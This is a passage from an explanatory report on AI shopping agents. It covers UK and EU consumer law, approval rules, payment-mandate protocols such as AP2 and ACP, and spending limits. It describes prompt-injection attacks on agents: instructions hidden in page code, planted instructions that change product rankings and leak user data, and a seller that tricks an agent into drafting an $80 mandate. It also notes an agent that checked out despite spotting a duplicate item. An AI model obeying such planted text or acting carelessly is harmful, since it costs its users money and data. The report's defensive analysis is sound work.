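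Disclosure duties are harder to apply when an agent does the buying. Before a sale, EU and UK shops must tell consumers the price, the seller's identity and the right to withdraw, and they must then confirm the contract in a lasting form such as an email. The consumer gets up to 12 extra months to withdraw if the shop fails to mention that right. If the shop sends the required information only to the agent, or the agent also manages the user's inbox and files the email away, the shop and the user will disagree about whether the consumer was informed.

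Some agents don't visit web pages and instead order through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data directly. Many consumer rules assume a person at a screen, and CERRE describes complying with them through an API as structurally impossible. Busch proposes building the rules' requirements into the technical protocols that agents and shops use. For example, an order confirmation could include the withdrawal deadline in a standard field, and the agent could remind the user before it passes. Busch also wants shops to let agents cancel and withdraw through standard APIs, according to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*.

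It is less clear how much information shops should have to provide. Critics of disclosure rules have long complained that people cannot absorb everything shops must tell them. Software can read far more, so lawmakers could demand more detail in machine-readable form. They could also demand less, reasoning that an agent can look things up itself, but then a user's protection would depend on how good the agent is. In Li and colleagues' large catalogue, the agent could have read every page of results but stopped at the first, which is a reason for caution about requiring less.

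### How far the CMA's guidance reaches

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, published two documents about AI agents on 9 March 2026. The first, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), is guidance for businesses whose agents deal with customers, for example by answering queries or processing refunds. A business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. It should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. It should also train the agent to respect cancellation rights and avoid misleading people, have a person check the agent's work regularly, and fix problems quickly.

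If the dishwasher shop's own sales agent had invented the shortage, this guidance would make it clear that the shop is responsible. It is much less useful for agents that work for the buyer. The closest of its four examples is a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. But the customer still makes the purchase.

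The second document, the research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), goes further with a case study of a personal agent that cancels subscriptions, switches providers and buys things within limits set by the user. The CMA lists hidden incentives, undisclosed limitations and bad switching decisions as risks under consumer law. Its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions, audit logs, and clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions. These points, which the CMA calls illustrative, concern what the agent provider owes its own user. Neither document covers what a shop owes a consumer whose agent it has deceived.

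The paper states that UK consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions. Malloch and Rust take this to include decisions a consumer delegates to a bot. That may be right, and it fits the CMA's general approach of looking at how a practice affects consumers' decisions rather than how new the technology is. The CMA has already used this approach against false urgency claims on websites. But most of the paper is about businesses that use AI on consumers, and one general sentence gives a court no guidance on how to apply the average-consumer test to a program.

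### Designs that fool only machines

The false stock notice was visible to everyone, so rules written for people can catch it. A shop could also hide an instruction to AI assistants in the page's code, or detect that a visitor is an agent and show it a different page. No person would ever see the trick. Existing and proposed bans on dark patterns differ in how easily they could cover this:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover a trick that only software sees? |
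|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | Most businesses | Possibly, as an unfair practice |
| Bans on unfair commercial practices (EU and UK) | Traders dealing with consumers | Doubtful, because the test concerns the average consumer's decision |
| Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (EU) | Online platforms | Doubtful, because it protects users' free and informed decisions |
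| Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act (EU, proposed) | All traders with an online interface | Arguable |
| European Law Institute's model rule | Businesses, where a legislature adopts it | Yes |

In the US, a practice can be unfair without deceiving anyone if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Users can hardly avoid a trick on a page they never see, though a shop might reply that they could have shopped without an agent. Federal law also requires clear terms and informed consent for online subscriptions that renew automatically, and California's privacy law does not recognize consent obtained through a dark pattern. Both rules are written for consent given by a person.

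Even for human shoppers, the EU's existing ban in Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the older directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing that directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply directly in every member state. Its Article 10 would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the ban would cover every trader with an online interface.

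Article 10 comes with a list of designs that would always be illegal. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal's full blacklist has 62 practices, ten of which are dark patterns, including creating an impression of scarcity. This would simplify the dishwasher case. Current EU law already blacklists false claims that an offer will last only a very short time, but a shop can argue that "last one in stock" is not a claim about time. Under the new list, a regulator could act against the notice without having to show its effect on the average consumer.

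Hidden instructions are harder to fit into Article 10 because the consumer never receives them and so isn't directly deceived or manipulated. They arguably still distort the consumer's economic behaviour, since they change what the consumer buys. But the 2005 directive, whose substance the proposal carries over, defines such distortion as impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A court that reads this definition literally would return to the objection that the consumer had already decided to delegate.

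The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, avoids this problem in its model rules on digital assistants. Its rule would ban interface designs that are likely to materially distort or impair an assistant's ability to perform its functions, so nobody would have to show that a person was misled. In a July paper for CERRE, Busch criticised EU law for protecting consumers from dark patterns but not the agents that act for them. In November, he welcomed the Commission's proposal, saying it closed gaps in EU law, including on shopping agents (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues 2026, in *Digitalregeln*). But the proposal's separate rules for those agents, in Articles 26 and 27, mainly concern what an agent must tell its user and when it must ask for confirmation, so they do not replace a ban on deceiving the agent.

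The Commission could later add new designs to the Article 10 list without asking Parliament for a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and would extend it to the whole blacklist. The power might let the Commission ban hidden instructions by name, but a shop could challenge an addition that goes beyond protecting consumers as Article 10 does. It would be safer for Parliament and the member states to include agents in the text while they negotiate it. They have time, since the rules would apply only 12 months after the final version enters into force.

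UK criminal law once had a similar gap. Under the older offences, a fraudster had to deceive a person, so tricking a machine did not count. The Fraud Act 2006 closed the gap by covering false representations made to a system or device, with or without human involvement. A shop that dishonestly feeds agents a false stock count for profit could therefore commit fraud in England even if a court finds that it misled no consumer. The Act may still not cover a hidden command to buy the more expensive product, because a command is neither true nor false.

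### Buyers outside consumer law

These rights depend on who the buyer is. If the agent had bought the same dishwasher for a company's kitchen, the company would have no 14-day right to withdraw, and Article 10 would not protect it. Businesses have some protection against misleading advertising in the EU and the UK, and can also use the general law on false statements. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought cases on behalf of small businesses. But a company whose purchasing agent overpays will mostly have to rely on its contracts.

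Consumer law covers only purchases from traders, so a user whose agent buys a second-hand dishwasher from a private individual loses most of these rights, including the right to withdraw. Consumers also can't withdraw from share trades their agents make, because EU and UK law exclude purchases whose price depends on movements in financial markets. Otherwise, buyers could wait two weeks and cancel only the trades that had lost money.

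An agent that trades on its own account, with a balance that no user supervises, is in the weakest position. It has no consumer rights of its own, because only a human being can be a consumer. A court would look for the person or company that set the agent running and treat the trades as theirs. A company would have the limited rights of a business, but a private individual might count as a consumer. If nobody comes forward as the owner, a shop has no one to whom it could owe a refund.

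## When the agent must ask its user before buying

Under an approval rule, the agent shows the user what it is about to buy and pays only if the user approves. This can stop a bad purchase before any money is lost, whereas a refund comes after the loss, and some purchases carry no right of withdrawal. Asking about every purchase would take away much of the benefit of having an agent, so someone has to decide which purchases justify interrupting the user.

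One way to decide is to compare what a question saves on average with the trouble of answering it. The agent should ask if

chance of a bad purchase × loss the user can't recover × chance the user spots it > cost of the interruption

Suppose 2% of an agent's purchases are bad, the user spots half of the bad ones when asked, and answering takes 25 cents' worth of the user's time. A bad bag of coffee might waste $5, so asking about coffee saves an average of 0.02 × 5 × 0.5 = 5 cents, which isn't worth the user's time. Asking about a non-refundable $600 flight saves an average of $6. Asking about a $600 television that the user can return for a $30 fee saves only 30 cents, so whether the user can undo a purchase may matter more than its price.

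### The three levels in Article 26

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would mostly let users decide when an agent must ask before buying. Its Article 26, which is not yet law, covers any "automated system". The proposal defines this as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without requiring human intervention. Lawyers at William Fry, writing in Legal 500, point out that this includes much more than chatbots. A program that reorders household supplies unprompted would qualify, and so would an AI agent that works under human oversight. Article 26's duties would apply to any business that offers such a system to consumers, whether a shop with its own assistant or a company whose agent buys from many shops.

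When consumers first use the agent, they would have to choose expressly among three levels, and could change their choice at any time:

- The agent asks before every contract.
- It asks only about contracts that meet criteria the consumer has set, such as a price above some maximum.
- It never asks.

Whenever the consumer has told the agent to ask before buying, the agent must first present the key information that EU law requires before a sale. At the third level, nobody reviews the purchase in advance, but according to the proposal's recitals the consumer keeps all the usual rights, so they could still return a dishwasher within 14 days.

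If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has any conflict of interest involving the merchant, Article 26(4)(b) would require the agent, at every level, to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. Sponsored suggestions are one of the examples in the recitals. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. The William Fry lawyers compare the rule to a human agent's duty of loyalty, the obligation to put the client first.

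The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that breaking any of the proposal's new digital-fairness duties would count as an unfair practice in itself. A regulator would not have to show that failing to ask the user changed what anyone bought.

### One shopping list, three levels

Suppose a user gives an agent a list of four items. The provider earns a commission on the running shoes but not on the other three items. At the middle level, the user has told the agent to ask about anything over $100.

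| Purchase | Ask about everything | Ask above $100 | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, $9 | Asks | Buys | Buys |
| Printer ink, $35 | Asks | Buys | Buys |
| Running shoes, $80, sponsored | Discloses the commission and asks | Discloses the commission and asks | Discloses the commission and asks |
| Vacuum cleaner, $220 | Asks | Asks | Buys |

The user answers four questions at the first level, two at the second and one at the third. If the provider earned a commission on all four items, the user would have to answer four questions at every level, even after choosing "never ask". That would give the provider a reason to charge a subscription instead, or to design a confirmation screen that people click through quickly. Article 10, the proposal's ban on manipulative interfaces, should cover such a screen.

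A price threshold is easy to understand but misses some of the ways agents lose money. The agent would buy the ink for $35 without asking, even though it may cost $20 elsewhere. A shop that guesses the threshold can charge just under it, such as $99. The headphones money pump takes only $2 a swap, so it would never trigger a question. Stopping it requires a criterion that counts purchases or adds up their cost, or a spending limit enforced outside the agent. The conflict rule also doesn't help against a shop that misleads the agent without paying the agent's provider.

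Article 26 excludes financial services. A company could therefore offer consumers a share-trading agent without giving them the three levels, even though they can't cancel a share trade afterwards. The article binds providers, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that a person builds for private use.

Article 27 would ease the information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated, for example when a user's agent orders from a shop's sales program through an API. This would partly answer the complaint that rules written for a person at a screen don't work between programs. The change is easiest to justify when the user has chosen never to confirm purchases, because no person would read the information before the sale anyway. A user who does confirm purchases still needs to know the price, the seller and the terms, even when the shop uses a sales program. Sibony and colleagues say people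 still need to examine how well the proposal protects consumers on subjects including AI agents.

### The Legal Context Protocol

Article 26 would not protect a company whose agent buys for the office, but the company can write its own approval rule. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard launched in June 2026, includes advice on writing one. It comes from Integra Ledger, a technology company, and the American Arbitration Association, which handles disputes outside the courts.

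The main purpose of the Legal Context Protocol is to keep a record of what the agent accepted. The seller puts a file at a fixed address on its website with a link to its terms. The protocol's *The Standard* requires only that link. A seller can also add a fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the document, which no longer matches if anyone changes a word. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the agent checks the terms against the fingerprint before it commits, the payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint to prove which terms applied.

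PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), a trade-press report from September, describes the Legal Context Protocol as halting expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. In its example, a consumer tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000, approving a budget but not every choice within it. The American Arbitration Association, however, describes the protocol as an audit trail that does not slow or block a deal.

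Both accounts make sense once it is clear whose software does the halting. The buyer's own software stops the purchase, following a policy that the buyer has written, and the Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* is only advice on what to put in it. It suggests asking a person about:

- any commitment above a set amount
- the first transaction with a seller
- terms under the law of a new jurisdiction
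- a dispute-resolution body that the buyer has not dealt with before
- anything the agent marks as anomalous

An agent that must ask before buying cannot sign until it gets approval. The approver may be "a supervisor agent with greater authority", so a purchase can pass this check without any person seeing it.

In the example in *Appendix A* of the Legal Context Protocol, a company lets its agent make single purchases of up to $10 from an online data service and sign contracts below $10,000. When the agent proposes a contract with a minimum spend of $25,000 a year, the software passes it to an employee, who reads the terms, the amount and the dispute clauses before approving it.

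These triggers would catch purchases that a price threshold misses. If the dishwasher shop were new to the buyer, the agent would have to ask before paying $400, whatever its price threshold. The check also reads only set fields, such as the amount and the jurisdiction, not the wording of the terms, which makes it harder for a seller to steer it with a hidden instruction. But a false "last one in stock" notice appears on the product page and not in the terms, so the record would not preserve it and the check would not examine it. Consumer law can also override terms that an agent has accepted and signed, as the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* acknowledges.

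### What supervision caught and missed

All these rules assume that a person who is asked will notice a bad purchase. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 mock websites, each containing one dark pattern. Six agents first tried the sites on their own. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding the pattern on 11 sites and stopping to ask the user on the other five.

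Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of its run, which they could pause. Letting the recording play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal. Nobody told them that the study was about dark patterns. These are the seven patterns with the most room for improvement, with the share of people who avoided each:

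| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70.0% | 100% |
| Choice that leads somewhere unexpected | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional account presented as required | 40.0% | 25.0% |

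Across all 16 patterns, the average rose from 72% to 85%. Supervision did better on ten patterns, equally well on four and worse on two. The paper's text lists 14 improvements, which seems to include the ties. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person can change a rate by nine points, and the drop for the optional account may be due to chance.

Supervision worked best against the extra item in the basket. Four of the six agents failed to deal with it when working alone, including one running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that saw the duplicate and went to the checkout anyway. Every supervisor avoided it, because a person who wanted one item and sees two knows that something is wrong. Hidden information is much harder to notice, and two-thirds of the supervisors missed the information made to look irrelevant.

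When working alone, Operator had stopped to ask on only the last five patterns in the table. It was right to ask, but supervisors often answered poorly. For example, three-quarters of them let it create an account that the site did not require. People working alone also found these five patterns the hardest, and supervisors did better than they did on four of the five, so being asked did not generally make people do worse.

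The 13-point gain probably overstates the benefit of approval. Tang and colleagues compared supervisors with people working alone, not with Operator working alone, which had avoided the pattern on 11 sites. Supervisors also often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Tang and colleagues counted this as avoiding the pattern, although a user who ends the task doesn't get the product.

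People also looked at less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised they might be too small only when revisiting the site.

### Approving without reading

People in the study mostly let the agent continue unless something looked odd. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why it had made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues conclude that people often approved without enough scrutiny because the agent seemed competent and its reasons were hard to see. They also warn that repeated confirmations are a heavy burden on users.

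That is evidence of careless approval, but not of fatigue, a decline in care as requests pile up. Each person supervised eight recordings in a session of about an hour, with none of their own money at risk. Someone whose agent places 60 orders a month may read the first request carefully and barely read the sixtieth, but the study could not measure this.

Even so, a rough calculation shows why fatigue would matter. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which loses $200 a month to exploitative offers, must ask its user to approve every purchase. If the user reads one request in ten and spots the problem in half of the bad purchases they read about, approval prevents 5% of the loss, or $10. Now suppose the agent asks only about purchases that meet certain criteria, which pick out 60% of the bad ones. If the user reads 80% of these requests because there are fewer of them, approval prevents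 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24% of the loss, or $48. These numbers are invented, but with criteria this good, asking selectively would prevent more of the loss unless the user read fewer than one in six of the selected requests.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, similarly advises companies to have software filter out agents' clear violations so that people see only the ambiguous cases. It also recommends deciding in advance what happens if nobody answers. For a shopping agent, the safe default is usually not to buy, even if a countdown timer is running.

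### When to keep the final click

The supervisors also provide the best evidence for keeping a final approval. They were often passive while the agent browsed, but when it explicitly asked them something, such as whether to place an order, they almost always examined the request before confirming. Asking once, just before payment, therefore seems a better use of a person's attention than having them watch every step. The basket and total are also on the screen at that point, so the user can catch an extra warranty or a second dishwasher, even if the agent added it because of an instruction hidden in a page.

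Many people want an agent to ask them before buying. Only 23% of US consumers trust AI to handle payments, according to PYMNTS. People in the study by Tang and colleagues were happy to let an agent search and fill in forms, but wanted to make important choices themselves, especially about money. One asked for the top three options instead of a single decision.

Approval has a drawback for the user even when it works. If shops and providers treat a click as proof that the user accepted everything about a purchase, the user may find it harder to complain if the purchase turns out to be bad. Tang and colleagues warn that without clear rules on liability, responsibility falls on users, who are the least able to manage the risk.

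The user's approval is worth requiring for purchases that are large, hard to reverse or from an unfamiliar seller, and for those on which the agent's provider earns a commission. For routine purchases such as coffee and printer ink, asking is mostly a nuisance. How much approval protects the user depends on what the request contains. If a shop falsely claims that a dishwasher is its last one, and the agent asks, "Dishwasher, $400, last one in stock. Approve?", the user has no more reason than the agent to doubt the claim.

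Tang and colleagues propose that the request show which parts of the page the agent read, which options it considered and which manipulative features it noticed. In the dishwasher case, the user would learn that the agent had stopped comparing prices after reading the notice, and might tell it to keep looking. But an agent that believed the notice may not mention it, so it would be safer for a separate program to check rival prices before the request goes out. The user would then see the $320 offer next to the $400 one.

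## Payment mandates and spending limits

A payment mandate records the terms of a purchase that a user has approved in advance, in a form that a shop or payment firm can check. For example, a user who wants a dishwasher as soon as its price drops may be asleep when that happens, so the mandate would specify the model, the shops and the highest acceptable price. A spending limit is a cruder control, in which software outside the agent adds up what it spends and refuses any payment that would take the total above a cap. Both can reduce what the user loses when a counterparty fools the agent.

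Large payment and AI companies have published four protocols, or shared technical rules, for such purchases. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop recognise an approved agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent its own card or payment token. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines mandates in detail. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, lets an agent check out through a shop's existing payment system.

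### One purchase from instruction to settlement

Suppose the user tells the agent to buy one dishwasher of a particular model, from either of two shops, for at most $420, then goes to bed. The steps below follow AP2's procedure for an absent user, with Visa's protocol added when the agent reaches the shop.

Every step relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since.

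Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts the terms but cannot approve them for the user. It passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, which displays them and asks the user to confirm, perhaps with a fingerprint. The trusted surface must not use a language model, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't change how it behaves. Once the user confirms, the trusted surface signs two documents with the user's key. The checkout mandate, for the shop, names the dishwasher and the two permitted shops. The payment mandate, for payment firms, sets the $420 maximum and names the same shops as payees. Both are "open" mandates because the shop and the final price are still undecided.

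The user's signature stops the agent from inventing permission or raising the maximum later. Each open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's secret key. The company that supplies the agent can sign with its own key instead of the user's, but shops then have to trust that the company asked the user.

The first shop the agent visits may want to know what sort of program it is dealing with. AP2 leaves this to other systems, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the agent signs its web request and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. The shop or its hosting company compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. These checks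 stop a malicious bot from posing as an approved agent and prevent anyone from altering the request on its way, but they don't show the agent whether the shop is honest.

The agent puts the dishwasher in the basket, and the shop signs the contents and the $400 price. The agent's software computes a fingerprint of the signed basket, similar to the one the Legal Context Protocol uses for contract terms. It copies the fingerprint into two "closed" mandates, one for the shop and one for the payment firms, and signs both with the agent's key. The shop can't then change the price unnoticed, and nobody can attach the payment to a different basket.

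The payment mandates go first to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's card details. The provider checks the user's signature on the open mandate and the agent's signature on the closed one. It confirms that $400 is within the limit and that the shop is a permitted payee. It then issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number and works only for this checkout. If a sales page had persuaded the agent to order a $1,200 model, the provider would not have issued a token.

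The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the user allowed this model and this seller, and that the fingerprint matches the current basket. These checks should stop the agent from buying a different appliance that costs less than $420.

Finally, the shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, so a thief can't spend a stolen token elsewhere. The processor then charges the card, and the processor and the shop each sign a receipt. The card network and the user's bank settle the payment as they would any other card purchase.

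The shop itself performs the product check, which keeps an honest shop from selling the agent the wrong appliance, but a dishonest shop may skip it. The credential provider is more independent, but it sees only the price, the payee, the payment method and the fingerprint in the payment mandate. If the shop skips the check, the mandate mostly helps afterwards, as evidence that the user never allowed the product.

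If the user is present, the procedure is shorter. The trusted surface shows the finished basket, and the user signs the closed mandates directly. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a shop that isn't sure it can meet an absent user's terms can require the user to return and confirm.

### How the protocols compare

ACP relies less on a record of the user's wishes and more on a restricted token. As Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, the shop keeps the official version of the basket, and the agent pays with a token restricted to an amount, a currency, a shop, a checkout session and an expiry time. Someone who stole the token for the $400 dishwasher couldn't use it to pay $900 or to pay another shop.

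Mastercard combines a restricted card with Verifiable Intent, a signed record it developed with Google. According to the Legal Context Protocol documentation, the record links a credential from the card issuer that identifies the shopper to an authorization signed by the shopper. A draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, lists the limits the authorization can contain. These limits are nearly the same as AP2's. When the shopper is absent, the record gives the shop enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

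| Protocol | Main job | What the parties sign | Limits | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Showing a shop that the agent is approved | The agent signs its request, and can sign shopper and payment details | Mainly an identity check | Open to shops and developers; Visa is still deploying the wider service, Intelligent Commerce |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Giving the agent its own card or token | The card issuer signs the shopper's identity, and the shopper signs the authorization | Amount, retailers, approval before checkout | Virtual card for agents launched on 17 September 2026 |
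| AP2 | Recording what the user allowed | The user signs the terms, the shop signs the basket, and the agent signs the final mandates if the user is absent | Products, shops, price range, total budget, frequency, dates | Version 0.2, from April 2026; no complete public deployment by August |
| ACP | Checking out through a shop's existing system | The agent's side can sign its requests, but need not | Amount, currency, shop, checkout session, expiry | In use since September 2025, when OpenAI launched it for purchases in ChatGPT |

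The protocols are partly complementary. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that Visa wants its protocol to work alongside ACP, and Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to fit AP2. A shop could therefore use Visa's signature to recognise an agent and still require a mandate before selling it anything.

### What a mandate proves

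A valid mandate is good evidence that the user allowed a purchase of this kind, at this price, from this seller, but not that the purchase was wise. If one permitted shop charges $400 and falsely claims that the item is its last one in stock, the agent may buy it there even though another permitted shop charges $320. The purchase would still pass every check, because the agent bought the right product model from a permitted shop for less than the $420 limit.

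AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It promises only that the limits will bound the damage when an attacker steers the agent toward a bad product. In this example, the agent can't spend more than $420. A maximum of $340 would have ruled out the first shop, but to set it, the user would have had to know what the dishwasher usually costs.

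Manipulation can also begin before the user signs. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi et al., 2026) demonstrates this on a test system. A user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. The seller's listing claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who may receive the money. The screen describes the $80 as headroom for the checkout. The user approves, and the seller charges $80 with all signatures valid.

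This attack also required a mistake by the agent's provider, an update that had weakened an internal check meant to compare the draft with the user's request. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state clearly when the money could go to any seller, and refuse a maximum above the one the user asked for. That refusal would work even if the user approved without reading, as supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study often did.

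*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) built a working AP2 prototype and attacked it with planted instructions. According to Aviv and colleagues' summary, these attacks could change how the agent ranked products and make it leak user data, despite the signed mandates.

A payment mandate doesn't make an agent's preferences consistent. An agent caught in a money pump prefers each swap when it makes it, so every swap can have a valid signature even though the series loses money.

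### Gaps in the protocols

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one kind of deployment. Many of the threats involve manipulated tools, a marketplace that hides which seller is behind an offer, or other problems around the signed documents, rather than forged signatures. Because no complete public deployment was available, they tested the attacks on a system they had built. The tests showed that the high-risk attacks are feasible but did not measure how common they are.

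Jiang and colleagues looked instead for gaps in the rules, by translating AP2, ACP and two other protocols into a mathematical form and using a program to search for sequences of permitted steps that end in a forbidden result. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, ten in AP2 and five in ACP. In AP2's published software, for instance, a developer could leave out the check that ties a payment to the final basket, and a poorly identified seller could pass for a permitted one with the same name and website. One version of ACP's interface didn't require the label that marks a repeated request as a retry, so an agent resending an order after a lost reply might pay twice.

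For each gap, Jiang and colleagues wrote a small repair and proved that it closed the gap while still allowing ordinary purchases. They caution that finding 40 inconsistencies in specifications doesn't prove that live services have the same 40 gaps, since companies often add their own checks. These gaps are among the easier problems to fix. Repairing them would stop duplicate payments and payments to the wrong seller, but wouldn't protect an agent that believes a false stock notice.

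AP2's protection against an agent using one mandate for two purchases also looks weak. The agent must not sign a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment firms may refuse the second purchase, but they don't have to. The protection therefore depends on the agent following the rules, even though AP2's designers distrust it. They suggest that ordinary code, not the language model, should check each mandate before it is signed with the agent's key, and a careful provider would do this.

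### Limits for an agent in a money pump

*Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes telling an agent how much budget it has left, which works only if the agent cooperates, from having a separate monitor stop it. The monitor may act too late to limit computing costs, because nobody knows what a call to a language model will cost until it finishes. A shopping limit is easier to enforce because the price is known before payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues for placing firm limits, such as caps and lists of approved counterparties, as close to the wallet as possible. Judgements about whether a purchase makes sense need other controls, such as alerts and human review.

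This example uses invented numbers. The headphones agent from the money pump pays $2 for each swap (A for C, C for B, then B for A). For 30 days, a counterparty offers these swaps as often as the limits allow.

| Limit | Most the agent can lose in 30 days |
|---|---|
| $100 per purchase | No maximum, because each swap costs only $2 |
| $300 a month | $300, after 150 swaps |
| Three swaps a day | $180, from one $6 cycle a day |
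| No buying back an item it has just given up | $4, after two swaps |

The monthly cap stops the loss at $300, but by then the agent has used up the money meant for everything else. The user's coffee order may fail because the agent spent the budget on headphones it already owned.

The amount an agent can lose under the limit of three swaps a day depends on the size of each payment. If the agent were willing to pay $20 a swap, it would lose $60 a day and $1,800 in 30 days under this limit alone, but the monthly cap would still stop it at $300, so it makes sense to use both limits.

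The buy-back rule does best because it detects the pattern. The agent swaps A for C and C for B, and the software refuses the third swap because it would return A. The software must store more than the last item the agent gave up. That item is C, so a rule that checked only the last item would allow the swap back to A. The agent ends up with B, which it likes less than the A it started with, so its full loss is more than $4.

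A counterparty can also get around the buy-back rule, for example by listing A under a new product number or using a longer cycle. With ten models instead of three, the agent would make nine swaps and lose $18 before the rule stopped it. The counterparty could then repeat the scheme with another product, such as kettles, so a total cap is still useful as a second defence.

Current protocols can express some of these limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* provides for a price range, a total budget and a frequency. A $300 budget in a mandate that expires after a month sets the monthly cap. The frequency settings run from "on demand" and daily to annually, so none of them limits the agent to three purchases a day. AP2's list of limits also has no buy-back rule. Developers can define one, but the credential provider sees prices and not products, and a shop can't see what the agent gave up elsewhere,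 so neither could enforce it reliably. The agent provider's own software would have to keep the transaction history, outside the language model.

### What limits cost

A spending cap can block good purchases as well as bad ones, especially late in the month. *APEX* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents paid for access to online services. Spending rules cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, compared with payment without rules. But only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the software blocked those that would exceed the budget. The experiment shows that software can enforce a cap, but not how many of the blocked purchases would have been worthwhile.

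When a spending cap blocks a good purchase, the user loses less than the purchase price because they keep the money. If the cap blocks an $80 pair of shoes that the user values at $95, the user is $15 worse off, plus the trouble of buying the shoes by hand. The loss is greater when the chance won't come again, as with concert tickets. Users who can answer in time avoid most of this loss if the agent asks for approval when a purchase exceeds the cap, instead of failing.

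Sellers and agents can also split spending to stay under a cap. If the user requires approval for purchases above $100, a shop can sell a $240 vacuum cleaner as a body for $90, a hose for $80 and a brush for $70. A limit on the day's total would catch this, but some systems don't keep a total. In *AIP* (2026), a proposal for passing permissions between agents, a permission to spend 50 cents sets a ceiling, but whoever checks it doesn't add up earlier payments. If an agent gives such permissions to ten helpers, it has authorized at least $5, and other software has to track the total.

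*AESP* (2026), another proposed protocol, handles spending totals better. It counts spending over rolling days, weeks and months, including payments it has approved but not yet completed. A rolling monthly cap of $300 stops an agent from spending $300 on 31 January and another $300 on 1 February, which a calendar-month cap would allow. AESP can also require a review before the first payment under a policy. However, it approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it. If a user adds a $50 limit but forgets about an old $500 one, the new limit gives no protection because the agent can still spend under the old one.

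The easiest mistake is to set the limit too high. A user annoyed by a few refused purchases may raise the monthly limit from $300 to $5,000. If exploitation costs that user $200 a month, the new limit will probably never stop any of it.

Programs can also misread the units of a spending limit. AP2's rules define the price range in cents, and one example correctly writes $200 as 20000, but another writes the maximum as 100.50. A program that reads cents as dollars would treat a $200 limit as $20,000.

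Several smaller limits usually protect better than one large one. A user who spends about $250 a month through the agent could allow $220 at a regular supermarket and $50 everywhere else. Most good purchases would still go through, and an unfamiliar seller could take at most $50 a month. Short mandate lifetimes also help. AP2's designers recommend that a mandate for an absent user last no longer than the task needs, and the samples in their documentation expire after an hour.

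### Who is using this

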